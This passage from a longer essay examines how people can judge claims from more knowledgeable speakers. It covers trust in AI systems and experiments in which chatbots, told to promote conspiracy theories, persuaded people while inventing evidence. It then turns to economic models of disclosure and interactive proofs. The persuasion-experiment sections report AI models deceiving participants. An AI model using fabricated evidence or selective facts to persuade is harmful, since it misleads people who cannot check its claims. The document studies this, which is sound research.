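In another of Millar's examples, people estimated the scientific consensus on climate change more accurately after reading that 97 percent of climate scientists believed humans were causing it. The improvement disappeared when they then read that there was no consensus. The false statement canceled the benefit of the true one, but this doesn't show that it left people worse off than if they had read neither. Millar also notes that people tend to reject claims that conflict with what they already believe. Someone who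 knows what climate scientists think may therefore be at less risk from one bad article than someone who has never thought about the subject.

Millar anticipates the charge of dogmatism and replies that it is humble to recognize how easily false claims can influence us. Millar doesn't ask laypeople to believe whatever experts say, and thinks open-mindedness requires them to listen only when this has a reasonable chance of leading them to the truth.

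The rule seems less likely to help people who are wrong about who the experts are. The television viewer in Levy's example trusts the scientists his channel invites, so he will follow the rule by avoiding mainstream science. Millar, like Anderson, thinks that laypeople can often find out what scientists agree on, and would call the viewer's trust unreasonable because belonging to his political group doesn't make someone competent in climate science. Even so, the rule would make him less likely to discover his mistake.

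The rule also makes laypeople rely on experts to notice when a consensus is wrong. Relying on them is usually sensible, but it fails if the whole field is biased or corrupt. The rule does not apply to the patient if surgeons disagree about operations like hers.

### AI systems as authorities

Some philosophers have begun to ask whether an AI system can be an authority. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Rico Hauswald thinks it can in a functional sense, because the knowledge gap between people and AI systems resembles the one between laypeople and human authorities. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. Whether they have it may matter for deciding who is responsible for a mistake, but it matters less to a patient who wants to know what her scan shows. She can trust a thermometer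 without regarding it as an expert. She needs to know how often the system is right about scans like hers.

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the output of a reliable AI system should not replace a user's own reasons. He thinks the objections to such replacement, called pre-emption, are stronger for AI than for human experts. Users often can't find out how a system reached its answer, and its general success may lead them to assume that it has already considered everything they know. It may also give no sign of hesitation when it is wrong.

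Lange recommends deferring to a reliable system by default, but withholding or reconsidering this trust if the question is outside the field in which the system has been validated, if the system has shown bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it, or if the user has reasons that the system probably didn't consider.

This is closer to Grundmann's view than it may seem. Grundmann also lets novices use evidence about the source, and his argument for pre-emption assumes that the authority has considered their reasons. It is hard to find out whether Lange's conditions hold. Lange thinks few current systems meet the requirements for authority, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close after rigorous clinical testing.

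*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) likewise proposes basing trust on properties that people can verify, including demonstrated competence. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning. But scrutiny helps only if people can recognize some of the system's mistakes, and it can do harm if they often overrule the system when it is right.

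Many AI systems now display a chain of thought, a written series of reasoning steps, before giving an answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that this display can make the system seem intellectually superior and encourage users to defer to it. Users might hope instead that the steps would let them follow the argument and rely less on the system's authority.

If an AI system can argue convincingly for either answer, the patient learns little more from being convinced by its explanation than from the answer alone. Its record on similar cases may still be a good reason to trust it. She can also test how easily it persuades her by asking for the strongest argument for the operation and, in a separate conversation, the strongest argument against it. If both convince her, she should give little weight to being convinced by either.

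## Whether truth has an advantage in persuasion

The patient can ask an AI system for the strongest case for the operation and then for the strongest case against it. Only one conclusion can be right, and if it tends to come with the more convincing case, she can learn something by comparing the two cases. The truth advantage is how much easier it is to argue convincingly for true claims than for false ones when the speaker's skill is the same.

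The ordinary persuader in the earlier table had a large truth advantage, and the highly skilled one had almost none. A large advantage protects a weak audience, because speakers who defend falsehoods will often fail even if nobody in the audience can find the flaws in their arguments. Without it, an audience that follows arguments will end up believing whatever the most skilled speakers want.

AI systems make it easy to measure the truth advantage because the same system can argue for either side. Researchers have used them to test whether false claims persuade people, whether they do so as well as true claims, and whether people still believe them after a correction.

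### Why true claims might be easier to defend

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms that guard against misinformation from others. A speaker gains by saying whatever will have the desired effect, whether or not it is true. If listeners had no defense against this, communication could stop benefiting them. People communicate all the time, which suggests that they adjust their trust well enough to benefit on average. Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them only because everyone watches where the others are going.

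Listeners can be vigilant about what a speaker says as well as about who is speaking. To understand a statement, a listener calls up related beliefs, and she may notice that the statement conflicts with them. If she thinks that Gil is a doctor and a friend tells her that he is 22, she has to reject the claim or revise a belief, because medical training takes years. A speaker who expects this kind of resistance can offer an argument. He starts from premises the listener already believes or will accept on his word, and shows her that it would be inconsistent to accept them and reject his conclusion. Sperber and colleagues think the main function of reasoning is to help speakers persuade vigilant listeners and to help listeners make sure they are convinced only when they should be. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, has since argued that people are not gullible and are, if anything, too hard to influence.

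True claims may be easier to defend than false ones. A false claim is more likely to conflict with something the listener knows, since true claims never conflict with each other. There is also usually more evidence for a true claim. Someone defending a false one is likely to run out of real evidence sooner and may have to invent some, which the listener might notice.

How much this helps depends on what the listener can check. Suppose eight studies show that an operation works and two show that it doesn't. A speaker arguing against the operation has to invent six studies to match the eight. If the patient has a 20 percent chance of catching each invented study, he will get away with all six only 26 percent of the time. If her chance is 1 percent, he will get away with them 94 percent of the time.

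He may not need to invent anything. If the patient doesn't know about the eight favorable studies, the two unfavorable ones may be enough to convince her. In the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the philosopher Dan Williams says that people can reason well and still reach false conclusions because they have seen selective evidence or trusted the wrong sources. He also doubts that false claims have telltale features. Emotional language is a commonly suggested sign, but honest people often have good reason to be emotional, and "enhanced interrogation" is a calm but misleading term for torture.

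Sperber and colleagues accept that vigilance works best face to face and doesn't prevent mistaken ideas and undeserved reputations from spreading through whole populations. When a revered authority contradicts what people believe, they may decide that they haven't understood the claim properly and leave its interpretation to the authority. An audience that knows it is outmatched has even more reason to do this.

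### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Some early experiments with AI were encouraging. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Pennycook concluded, in an article by MIT Sloan, that "evidence matters much more than we thought it did". But their chatbot argued only against the theories, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would have been just as persuasive arguing for them.

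*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 3,996 American adults in total, in which AI argued for or against conspiracy theories. The first three used OpenAI's GPT-4o and appeared in the January version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. A July revision added the fourth, which used four newer models.

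Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. The chatbot was allowed to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. Participants typically sent it four or five messages and then rated their belief again. The researchers fact-checked the theories and found that 91 percent were false and 2 percent were true, so a chatbot that argued for a theory was nearly always arguing for something false.

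| Model | Change in belief after arguments for the theory | Change in belief after arguments against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

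False claims clearly persuaded people. When GPT-4o was allowed to lie, it was about as persuasive arguing the false side as the true side. The first experiment was precise enough to make a truth advantage of more than about one point unlikely, but the second could not rule out an advantage of three or four points. Removing the safeguards made little difference because the standard model argued for conspiracy theories just as readily.

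Claude, Grok and Gemini moved people further than GPT-4o did, by an average of about 20 points in each direction. Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the theories and Gemini when it argued against them, so truth had no consistent advantage here either. Gemini made the most false claims of the three and was the least successful at promoting the theories, which suggests that making more false claims doesn't necessarily make a model more convincing.

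The truth had one advantage that does not show up in the averages: large changes in people's ratings were more common when the chatbot argued against a theory than when it argued for one. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against their theory changed their rating by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. The fourth experiment found the same pattern. The chatbot could still persuade many people that a theory might have some merit.

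In the first two experiments, participants thought the misleading chatbot was less adversarial and told them more that was new. In the first experiment, they also rated its arguments higher, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. This may be because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the misleading chatbot was agreeing with them. However, when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model argued as instructed, the chatbot that argued against the theories had slightly better ratings, so it is unclear which one people generally prefer. The difference in the pooled ratings didn't detectably depend on how many false claims the chatbot made, so it isn't evidence that people noticed the lies.

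### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Conspiracy theories are unusual claims that people often have feelings about. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) instead used a quiz in which each question had two possible answers. Quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

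Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 89 percent of the time when it was right and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85 and 35 percent. These gaps overstate truth's advantage in persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone got 70 percent of the answers right. Even a persuader who said nothing would have seemed to succeed 70 percent of the time when assigned the right answer and 30 percent when assigned the wrong one.

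A fairer comparison uses the shares of wrong and right answers that the persuaders changed. Claude raised accuracy from 70 to 82 percent when arguing for right answers and lowered it to 55 percent when arguing for wrong ones. Human persuaders raised it to 78 percent and lowered it to 62. Claude therefore corrected about 41 percent of the answers that people would have got wrong and reversed 22 percent of those they would have got right. For human persuaders, the figures were 26 and 11 percent. On this measure, true claims still have an advantage of about two to one.

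Much of this could be due to what the quiz takers already knew. Suppose they knew 40 percent of the answers and guessed the rest, getting half of those right. They would then score the observed 70 percent. If nobody could talk them out of an answer they knew, every right answer the persuaders talked them out of must have been a lucky guess.

| Persuader | Unlucky guesses corrected | Lucky guesses spoiled |
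|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 51% |
| Paid humans | 26% | 26% |

On these assumptions, true claims had no advantage among people who were guessing. A good argument can probably talk some people out of answers they know, so this result may be overstated. But the calculation shows that a truth advantage can come entirely from the audience's own knowledge, which a novice lacks.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) contains some evidence that discussion also contributes to truth's advantage. In one experiment, true claims did better than false ones when people discussed them with a persuader, but not when people received only a hint. If prior knowledge alone explained the advantage, true hints should also have done better than false ones.

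Another experiment in that paper compared human and AI persuaders. Humans had a statistically significant truth advantage, while the AI systems had a smaller, non-significant one. The human persuaders did worst when they argued for claims they knew to be false. However, they argued for the truth about as successfully on questions they had initially got wrong (57 percent) as on those they had got right (55 percent). People may be bad at lying because it makes them uncomfortable or because they can't think of evidence quickly. An AI system can produce a false argument as fluently as a true one, so audiences may lose a protection they have had against human liars.

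In an older experiment, deceptive explanations from GPT-3 were more convincing than honest ones. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), 1,192 people rated true and false news headlines before and after reading the explanations.

### How facts persuade, including invented ones

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which argued for a particular position. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked better than any other instruction, including instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. It made the models 27 percent more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. Across instructions, each additional factual claim in a conversation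 was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the conditions estimated to be the most persuasive, the models made about 22 factual claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent of those claims were inaccurate.

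The inaccurate claims may have been a side effect of producing many claims quickly, since a model may run out of accurate ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The study also can't show whether true conclusions are easier to defend, because it measured only the accuracy of the evidence, and many political positions are neither true nor false.

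A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models against better human opponents. The researchers recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the issues and prepare. The AI systems still changed people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Their lead disappeared when the researchers limited an AI system to the debaters' message length and writing speed and compared it with debaters who had had extra coaching. Limiting the AI's messages in this way reduced the number of factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12.

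Listeners could hardly tell whether the claims were accurate. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' impression that their partner had lied or made things up, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. In a 14-minute conversation with 37 factual claims, a listener has about 23 seconds for each claim, including time to write replies. The chance of catching an invention may therefore be closer to 1 percent than to 20 percent, the two rates in the example of the invented studies.

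If audiences can't catch false claims, developers can try to stop models from making them. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It raised belief in conspiracy theories by only 4.6 points, but reduced belief about as well as it had without that instruction. In about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really try. It often started to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory.

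When GPT-4o did argue for a theory under this instruction, its effect was 64 percent as large as the standard model's. It could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, like a speaker who mentions only the two unfavorable studies. Even when GPT-4o was allowed to lie, most of its claims in favor of conspiracy theories were not false. In the most accurate quarter of those conversations, it still raised belief by about 11 points. So checking each statement separately is not enough to protect an audience.

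OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, was instructed to argue for the theories and allowed to invent evidence, but it argued against them in 62.5 percent of conversations and refused in another 15.6 percent. Participants' belief fell by 14 points on average, and only 3.6 percent of the model's claims were false. The model's behavior gave truth a large advantage in these conversations, without listeners needing to be any better at spotting lies.

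### After the conversation

People readily gave up the false beliefs when corrected. After the misleading conversations, Costello and colleagues told participants that the chatbot might have used false information. Participants then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. With the standard model, belief ended about 3 points below its starting level.

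In the fourth experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory also received the correction, and they kept their new opinion. So the correction didn't just make people distrust whatever the chatbot had told them. True and false claims may be equally persuasive at first, but the effect of true claims seems to hold up better under scrutiny.

However, few people who believe a lie will get a correction this good. It came within minutes, included a warning from the people responsible for the deception, and addressed each false claim. Participants gave their final rating immediately afterwards, so the experiments don't show how long the improvement lasted.

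Persuasion also fades over time. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The effect of talking to an AI system had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the effect of talking to a human persuader was no longer detectable. One conversation may do little lasting harm, but people who talk to the same system every day may be persuaded again before the effect fades.

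People also seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After arguments against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. After arguments for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by only 8 or 9 points with Claude and Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant.

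Costello and colleagues suggest that people hesitate to share things that might be false, perhaps because sharing them could damage their reputation. This could slow the spread of false claims even if they are as persuasive as true ones. But the posts in the study were imaginary, and such caution doesn't help someone making a private decision, such as whether to have an operation.

### Audiences that could have checked

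Most of the people in these experiments could have looked up what the AI systems told them. Liu and colleagues banned web searches during their quiz, but its trivia answers were easy to find. Anyone who heard that the government was controlling people with chemtrails could have read about aircraft condensation afterwards. The experiments mostly show what happens when people don't check claims, and some audiences can't check them.

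Those audiences are probably easier to mislead. They have less knowledge for a false claim to conflict with, and fewer chances to learn that a speaker is unreliable. In the quiz, people had to know some of the answers to catch Claude's errors. As they went on, they became less likely to follow its wrong answers but stayed about as likely to follow its right ones. Liu and colleagues found this change especially clear among people who had remained at least 80 percent confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. They followed Claude 73 percent of the time before this happened and 60 percent afterwards.

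Corrections also depend on someone knowing the truth. GPT-4o could rebut the false claims about conspiracy theories because people had already investigated the theories and published their findings. If an AI system makes a false claim about a proof or design that nobody else understands, there may be no one who can correct it.

Instructing a model to be accurate doesn't require the audience to know anything, so it could protect even people who can't evaluate the model's claims at all. But the model must be able to tell which claims are true, and the audience has to trust that the developer gave the instruction and that the model follows it. Claude, Gemini and Grok all promoted conspiracy theories when the researchers asked them to. Someone who can't check a model's claims would need to know what its developer, or whoever wrote its instructions, wants her to believe.

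## What a speaker's interests reveal

A listener who knows what a speaker wants can sometimes work out what the speaker knows. If a surgeon advises against an operation that would earn him a large fee, a patient who can't read the scans can still see that he had a reason to recommend it. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most economic models of this kind of reasoning assume either that speakers can say anything they like or that they can withhold information but can't lie.

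### Talk that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what economists now call cheap talk, in which a speaker can send any message without penalty and the listener can't verify it. The paper shows that a biased speaker will in effect report only a range containing the truth, even if he knows the truth exactly.

Suppose the right dose of a drug for a patient is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 gram. Her doctor knows the right dose and she doesn't. She wants to take that dose, but he wants her to take 1/20 of a gram more, perhaps because he earns a little from sales. For each of them, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the dose she takes and the dose they want her to take.

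The doctor can't credibly tell her the exact dose. If she believed any number he gave, he would add 0.05. If she subtracted 0.05 to correct for this, he would add 0.10. But she can believe him when he says the dose is low, medium or high, as long as those words stand for the right ranges.

| Doctor's message | Right dose | Dose the patient takes |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 g | 0.07 g |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 g | 0.30 g |
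| "High" | 0.47 to 1 g | 0.73 g |

The patient takes the middle of the range the doctor names. If the right dose is 0.13 grams, the doctor wants her to take 0.18. That is halfway between the 0.07 she takes if he says "low" and the 0.30 she takes if he says "medium", so he doesn't mind which he says. If the right dose is any lower, saying "medium" would make her take more than even he wants, so he says "low".

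For the doctor to be indifferent at each cut-off, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times his bias. His bias here is 0.05 grams, so each range has to be 0.2 grams longer. Three ranges fit, with lengths of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53 grams. A fourth wouldn't fit, because even if the lowest range had no length, the other three would take up 1.2 grams, which is more than the 1 gram available. If his bias were 1/4 of a gram or more, even two ranges wouldn't fit, and the patient would learn nothing from him.

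The lowest range is the narrowest, so the patient learns most when the doctor recommends a low dose, which is the advice a doctor who profits from sales has least reason to give.

Without any advice, she would take half a gram and miss the right dose by 0.25 grams on average. The three messages reduce this to about 0.10. But if she let the doctor choose the dose, she would always be just 0.05 grams off. When a speaker's bias is small, a listener can do better by letting him decide than by interpreting his advice, because the speaker then has no reason to be vague. This only works if she can't change the dose after hearing it, because otherwise the doctor would start exaggerating again.

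The three messages are the best the two can do by talking. They could also end up with her ignoring him, which gives him no reason to choose his words carefully. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the speaker learns the truth, both sides prefer the outcome with the most messages. In that outcome, the listener does better the closer the speaker's preferences are to hers.

### Reading silence as bad news

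An audience can learn much more when speakers can prove what they say. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considers a seller whose statements buyers can check for free after the sale. The seller can't get away with lying, but he can say as little as he likes. A seller with a poor product might keep quiet, hoping buyers will assume that it is average.

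In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. Suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely.

1. If buyers assume that an unlabeled box holds the average of 50 apples, any seller with more than 50 will label the box.
2. The unlabeled boxes then hold 25 apples on average. Once buyers realize this, sellers with more than 25 will label theirs too.
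3. The average in the remaining boxes falls to about 12, so sellers with more than 12 add labels.
4. This continues until only the empty boxes have no label.

Economists call this unraveling, and it also applies to vague labels. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer's best attitude is "extreme skepticism", assuming the worst about anything the salesman leaves out. The salesman then does best to disclose everything. The result holds even for a single seller who will never meet the buyer again.

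The argument requires evidence that the audience can easily check. Grossman points out that a doctor who wanted to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers might first have to give the patient four years of medical training. The doctor could claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody could verify it. If the patient assumed the worst about everything a doctor couldn't prove to her, she would turn away an excellent one.

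The audience must also know that the speaker has the evidence. If half of the sellers had never counted their apples, buyers would expect about 41 apples in an unlabeled box, and sellers who knew they had fewer could hide among those who hadn't counted. Even if only one seller in ten hadn't counted, sellers who knew they had fewer than 24 apples would keep quiet.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she has heard. She may learn very little from such a selection. Suppose there are 20 studies of an operation, and each has a 70 percent chance of a favorable result if the operation works and a 30 percent chance if it doesn't. A surgeon who can choose three studies to show the patient will find three favorable ones about 96 percent of the time even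 if the operation doesn't work, so seeing three favorable studies has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04. If the patient picked three studies at random and all were favorable, the ratio would be almost 13.

People don't seem to be as skeptical as the theory requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and those who expected more trust withheld more.

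In the apple market, if buyers thought an unlabeled box held 30 apples, every seller with fewer than 30 would leave the label off, and buyers would pay for about 15 more apples per box than they got. Feedback could help buyers learn this, but only if they opened the boxes. A patient who never finds out what her surgeon didn't tell her gets no such feedback. A column on VoxEU, an economics policy site, suggests that policymakers help customers understand "the sound of silence".

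### Rivals and advocates

If an audience can't infer what a speaker is withholding, it may help to hear from a second speaker who wants to reveal it. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a decision maker may not need competition if she is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and the parties' interests, since she can draw the right conclusions from what a single party leaves out. If she lacks this sophistication or knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can make up for the lack if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

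As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarize it, Milgrom and Roberts's condition is that, whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known. Suppose a surgeon earns money if a patient has an operation, and a physiotherapist earns money if the patient chooses exercises instead. Each will point out whatever the other leaves out about the two treatments, so the patient doesn't have to interpret anyone's silence. But if most people with her kind of back pain recover without treatment, neither has a reason to mention it, because both want her to choose some treatment. She may not know enough to ask whether she needs any.

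Competition also works less well when presenting evidence is expensive. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs*, competing parties typically never reveal all their information, and the decision maker may do better if she bars one of them from reporting. Vaccari (2022), in *Efficient Communication in Organizations*, is more favorable to competition. In his model, speakers can misreport what they know but are penalized for it. Only one simple arrangement, which is adversarial and public, gets the truth to the decision maker without waste and withstands collusion between the speakers. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge rely on a similar hope that competition will bring out the truth.

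Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a different reason for using opposed parties, which concerns the search for evidence. Suppose the patient hires one researcher to look for evidence both for and against the operation. If he finds some of each, it may cancel out and leave her as undecided as if he had found nothing. When she can't judge his work and can pay him only according to her decision, she can't reward him for finding both without also rewarding him for doing nothing. She can instead hire an advocate for each side and reward each when the decision goes their way, which gives both a reason to search. But each also has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so she depends on the opposing advocate to find it.

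### Services the buyer cannot judge afterwards

Disclosure and competition both depend on evidence that the audience can understand. Grossman suggests that when quality is too hard to describe or verify, a seller can instead offer a warranty against some visible failure, like the mechanic's promise of a refund if the car still stalls. If the warranty provides less than full cover, the buyer can infer that the seller expects failures.

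A car may run well after a repair it didn't need. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence goods" for products and services like this. In *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter write that a buyer of a credence good can see how well things turned out, but can't judge whether she got what she needed, and sometimes can't even tell what she got.

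A dishonest mechanic can do more work than the car needs (overtreatment), do too little to fix it (undertreatment), or bill for work he hasn't done (overcharging). Dulleck and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a doctor's relative. Overtreatment may partly explain the gap, though doctors and their families may also be healthier or more reluctant to have surgery. There is a similar difference between how real estate agents sell their own houses and how they sell their clients'.

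Dulleck and colleagues studied two rules that could protect the buyer. Under liability, the seller must do enough to solve the problem, but he can still do too much or overcharge. Under verifiability, the buyer can see what work the seller did, so he can't bill for work he didn't do, but she still doesn't know whether she needed the work he did. In theory, either rule alone ensures that buyers get the right treatment.

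Suppose a small repair costs a mechanic $200 and a large one costs $600. With verifiability alone, the customer can work out his incentives from his prices. If he charges $300 and $900, he makes $100 on small repairs and $300 on large ones, so she should expect him to recommend a large one whatever is wrong. If he charges $300 and $700, he makes $100 either way and has no reason to mislead her. Since customers will pay more when they expect the right repair, he should choose prices like these. With liability alone, he may bill for a large repair every time, but he makes the most money by doing the cheapest repair that works. The customer may pay too much, but she gets a working car and he doesn't waste parts.

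Dulleck and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, where 936 participants played buyers and sellers under 16 combinations of rules. Liability made a large difference, while verifiability had at best a minor effect. Letting buyers recognize sellers they had dealt with before made little difference. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient, because sellers often provided too little to solve the buyer's problem.

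Verifiability may have done so badly because it works only if buyers infer sellers' motives from their prices and sellers expect them to do so. Liability protects even buyers who don't make this inference, but it has limits. In *Expert Costs and the Role of Verifiability*, Li, Ouyang and Zhang (2023) analyze a market in which some experts can fix major problems more cheaply than others. With liability alone, some major problems never get fixed. When verifiability is added, experts sometimes waste a costly major treatment on a minor problem.

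### What the audience has to work out

In most of these models, the speaker has more information than the audience but is no better at reasoning. The models also assume that the audience knows what the speaker wants and what he could have said, and can work out what he would say in every situation. Each of these assumptions is doubtful when the gap in ability is large.

A listener who misjudges a speaker's interests will misread his advice. Suppose the patient thinks her doctor's bias is 1/20 of a gram when it is really 1/4. He will never say "low", and he will say "high" whenever the right dose is above 0.27 grams. If she interprets his words as if his bias were 1/20, she will miss the right dose by about 0.19 grams on average instead of the 0.10 she expects. She can't discover her mistake from the messages, because a doctor with only a slight bias would also say "medium" or "high" for some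 doses.

The listener may also not know what to ask about. *Strategic Argumentation* describes a patient who doesn't know which factors should affect her choice of treatment and relies on a doctor who may profit from one of the options. A buyer notices when a box of apples has no label because she knows the seller could have written one, but a patient who has never heard of a test can't be suspicious when her doctor doesn't mention the result. A speaker who reasons much better than his audience can probably find many facts to leave out without their noticing, and many true statements that they will misinterpret.

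Liability is less vulnerable to this problem. A customer can hold a mechanic to his guarantee without knowing what the mechanic wanted, what he left out or how a carburetor works. But someone has to be able to recognize the failure while the person liable can still be made to pay, which may be impossible with a drug meant to prevent strokes.

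## Checking a claim by questioning whoever makes it

The weaker party can sometimes test a claim before relying on it, by asking questions that nobody could reliably answer if the claim were false. A guarantee, by contrast, pays out only after something has gone wrong. Computer scientists call this kind of questioning an interactive proof. The stronger party, who makes and supports the claim, is the prover, and the weaker party, who decides whether to accept it, is the verifier. An interactive proof protects the verifier even if the prover is far more intelligent and completely dishonest.

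### The color-blind verifier

*Zero Knowledge Proof in a Nutshell* gives a simple example. Peggy has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other is green. Victor is color-blind, so the balls look the same to him, and he suspects they are the same. He holds one in each hand, shows them to Peggy and puts them behind his back. He secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls, shows them to her again and asks whether he swapped them.

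If the balls differ in color, Peggy will always know whether Victor swapped them. If they don't, she sees the same thing either way, so she has to guess and will be right half the time. Her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. Twenty right answers therefore have a likelihood ratio of over a million in favor of her claim. Even if Victor had given her claim only one chance in a thousand, he should now be 99.9 percent confident in it.

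Victor still can't see any difference between the balls, and he hasn't learned which one is red. As Scientific American says of such proofs, "Certainty does not require understanding." Being persuasive doesn't help Peggy, because nothing she says can improve her chance of guessing a coin toss. Victor must keep his hands hidden, though, because if there were a mirror behind him, Peggy could pass the test with two red balls.

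The test shows only that Peggy can tell the balls apart, which she could also do if one had a scratch he hadn't noticed.

### Soundness and completeness

A check is sound if false claims rarely pass whatever the prover does, and complete if true claims honestly defended usually pass. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, made these ideas precise. In their definition, the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier has to finish in polynomial time, which means that his work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. For any number k, and any claim whose length n is large enough, an interactive proof must satisfy two conditions:

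- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, the verifier accepts it from the honest prover with probability at least 1 − 1/n^k.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, the verifier accepts it with probability at most 1/n^k, whatever prover he faces.

The verifier only has to trust that his own coin tosses are random. He doesn't need to trust the prover or know how she works. The exact error rates matter little, because he can reduce them by repeating the test.

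The definition doesn't require that anyone can prove a false claim false. A failed test may therefore mean only that the prover wasn't good enough. If Peggy were color-blind too, she would fail even if one ball were red and the other green.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe an arithmetic version of the ball test. When you divide a square number by 7, the remainder is always 0, 1, 2 or 4, so 3 is a "nonsquare". To test this, the verifier secretly picks a random number, such as 2, and squares it to get 4. He then tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover 4 or 4 × 3 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 5. If 3 is a nonsquare, multiplying by it turns squares into nonsquares, so a prover who can recognize squares can tell which he sent. If 3 were a square, he would be sending her a random square either way, and she would have to guess. With 7, anyone can check the answer directly.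 But when Goldwasser and colleagues wrote, nobody knew a fast way to recognize squares when the divisor was a very large number with unknown factors.

Researchers now use such protocols to test AI agents as provers. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) includes six families of problems in which a false claim has less than a one in eight million chance of passing.

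### Checking a product without multiplying

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A prover claims that A times B is a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last number should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50.

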